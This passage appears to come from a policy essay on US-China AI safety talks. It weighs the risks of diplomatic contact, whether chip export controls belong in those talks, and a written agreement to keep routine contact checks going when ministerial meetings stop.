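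Contact with a rival may also harm the people involved. Outsiders may see it as improper dealings with an adversary, and the talks themselves can become a bargaining tool. The Carnegie Endowment wants Washington to reject any deal that eases controls on AI chips in return for Chinese safety commitments. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, would keep export controls out of the talks and limit the talks to a modest exchange of technical practice, between delegations that pair senior officials with experts. *China US launch AI dialogue* reports that Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants reciprocal exchange on incidents and testing methods, but says China would not accept being brought into frameworks defined by the United States alone.

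A narrow agenda leaves less to bargain over, but a government can still cancel a meeting in anger, as China did in 2022. Meetings that both sides have praised in public are the most tempting to cancel. Contact checks are less tempting because nobody outside the two offices knows they happen. Washington and Beijing could agree in writing to continue the quarterly checks and monthly notes even when ministers stop meeting. Either could break the agreement, but it would then risk missing the next warning about an AI agent in its own hospitals.
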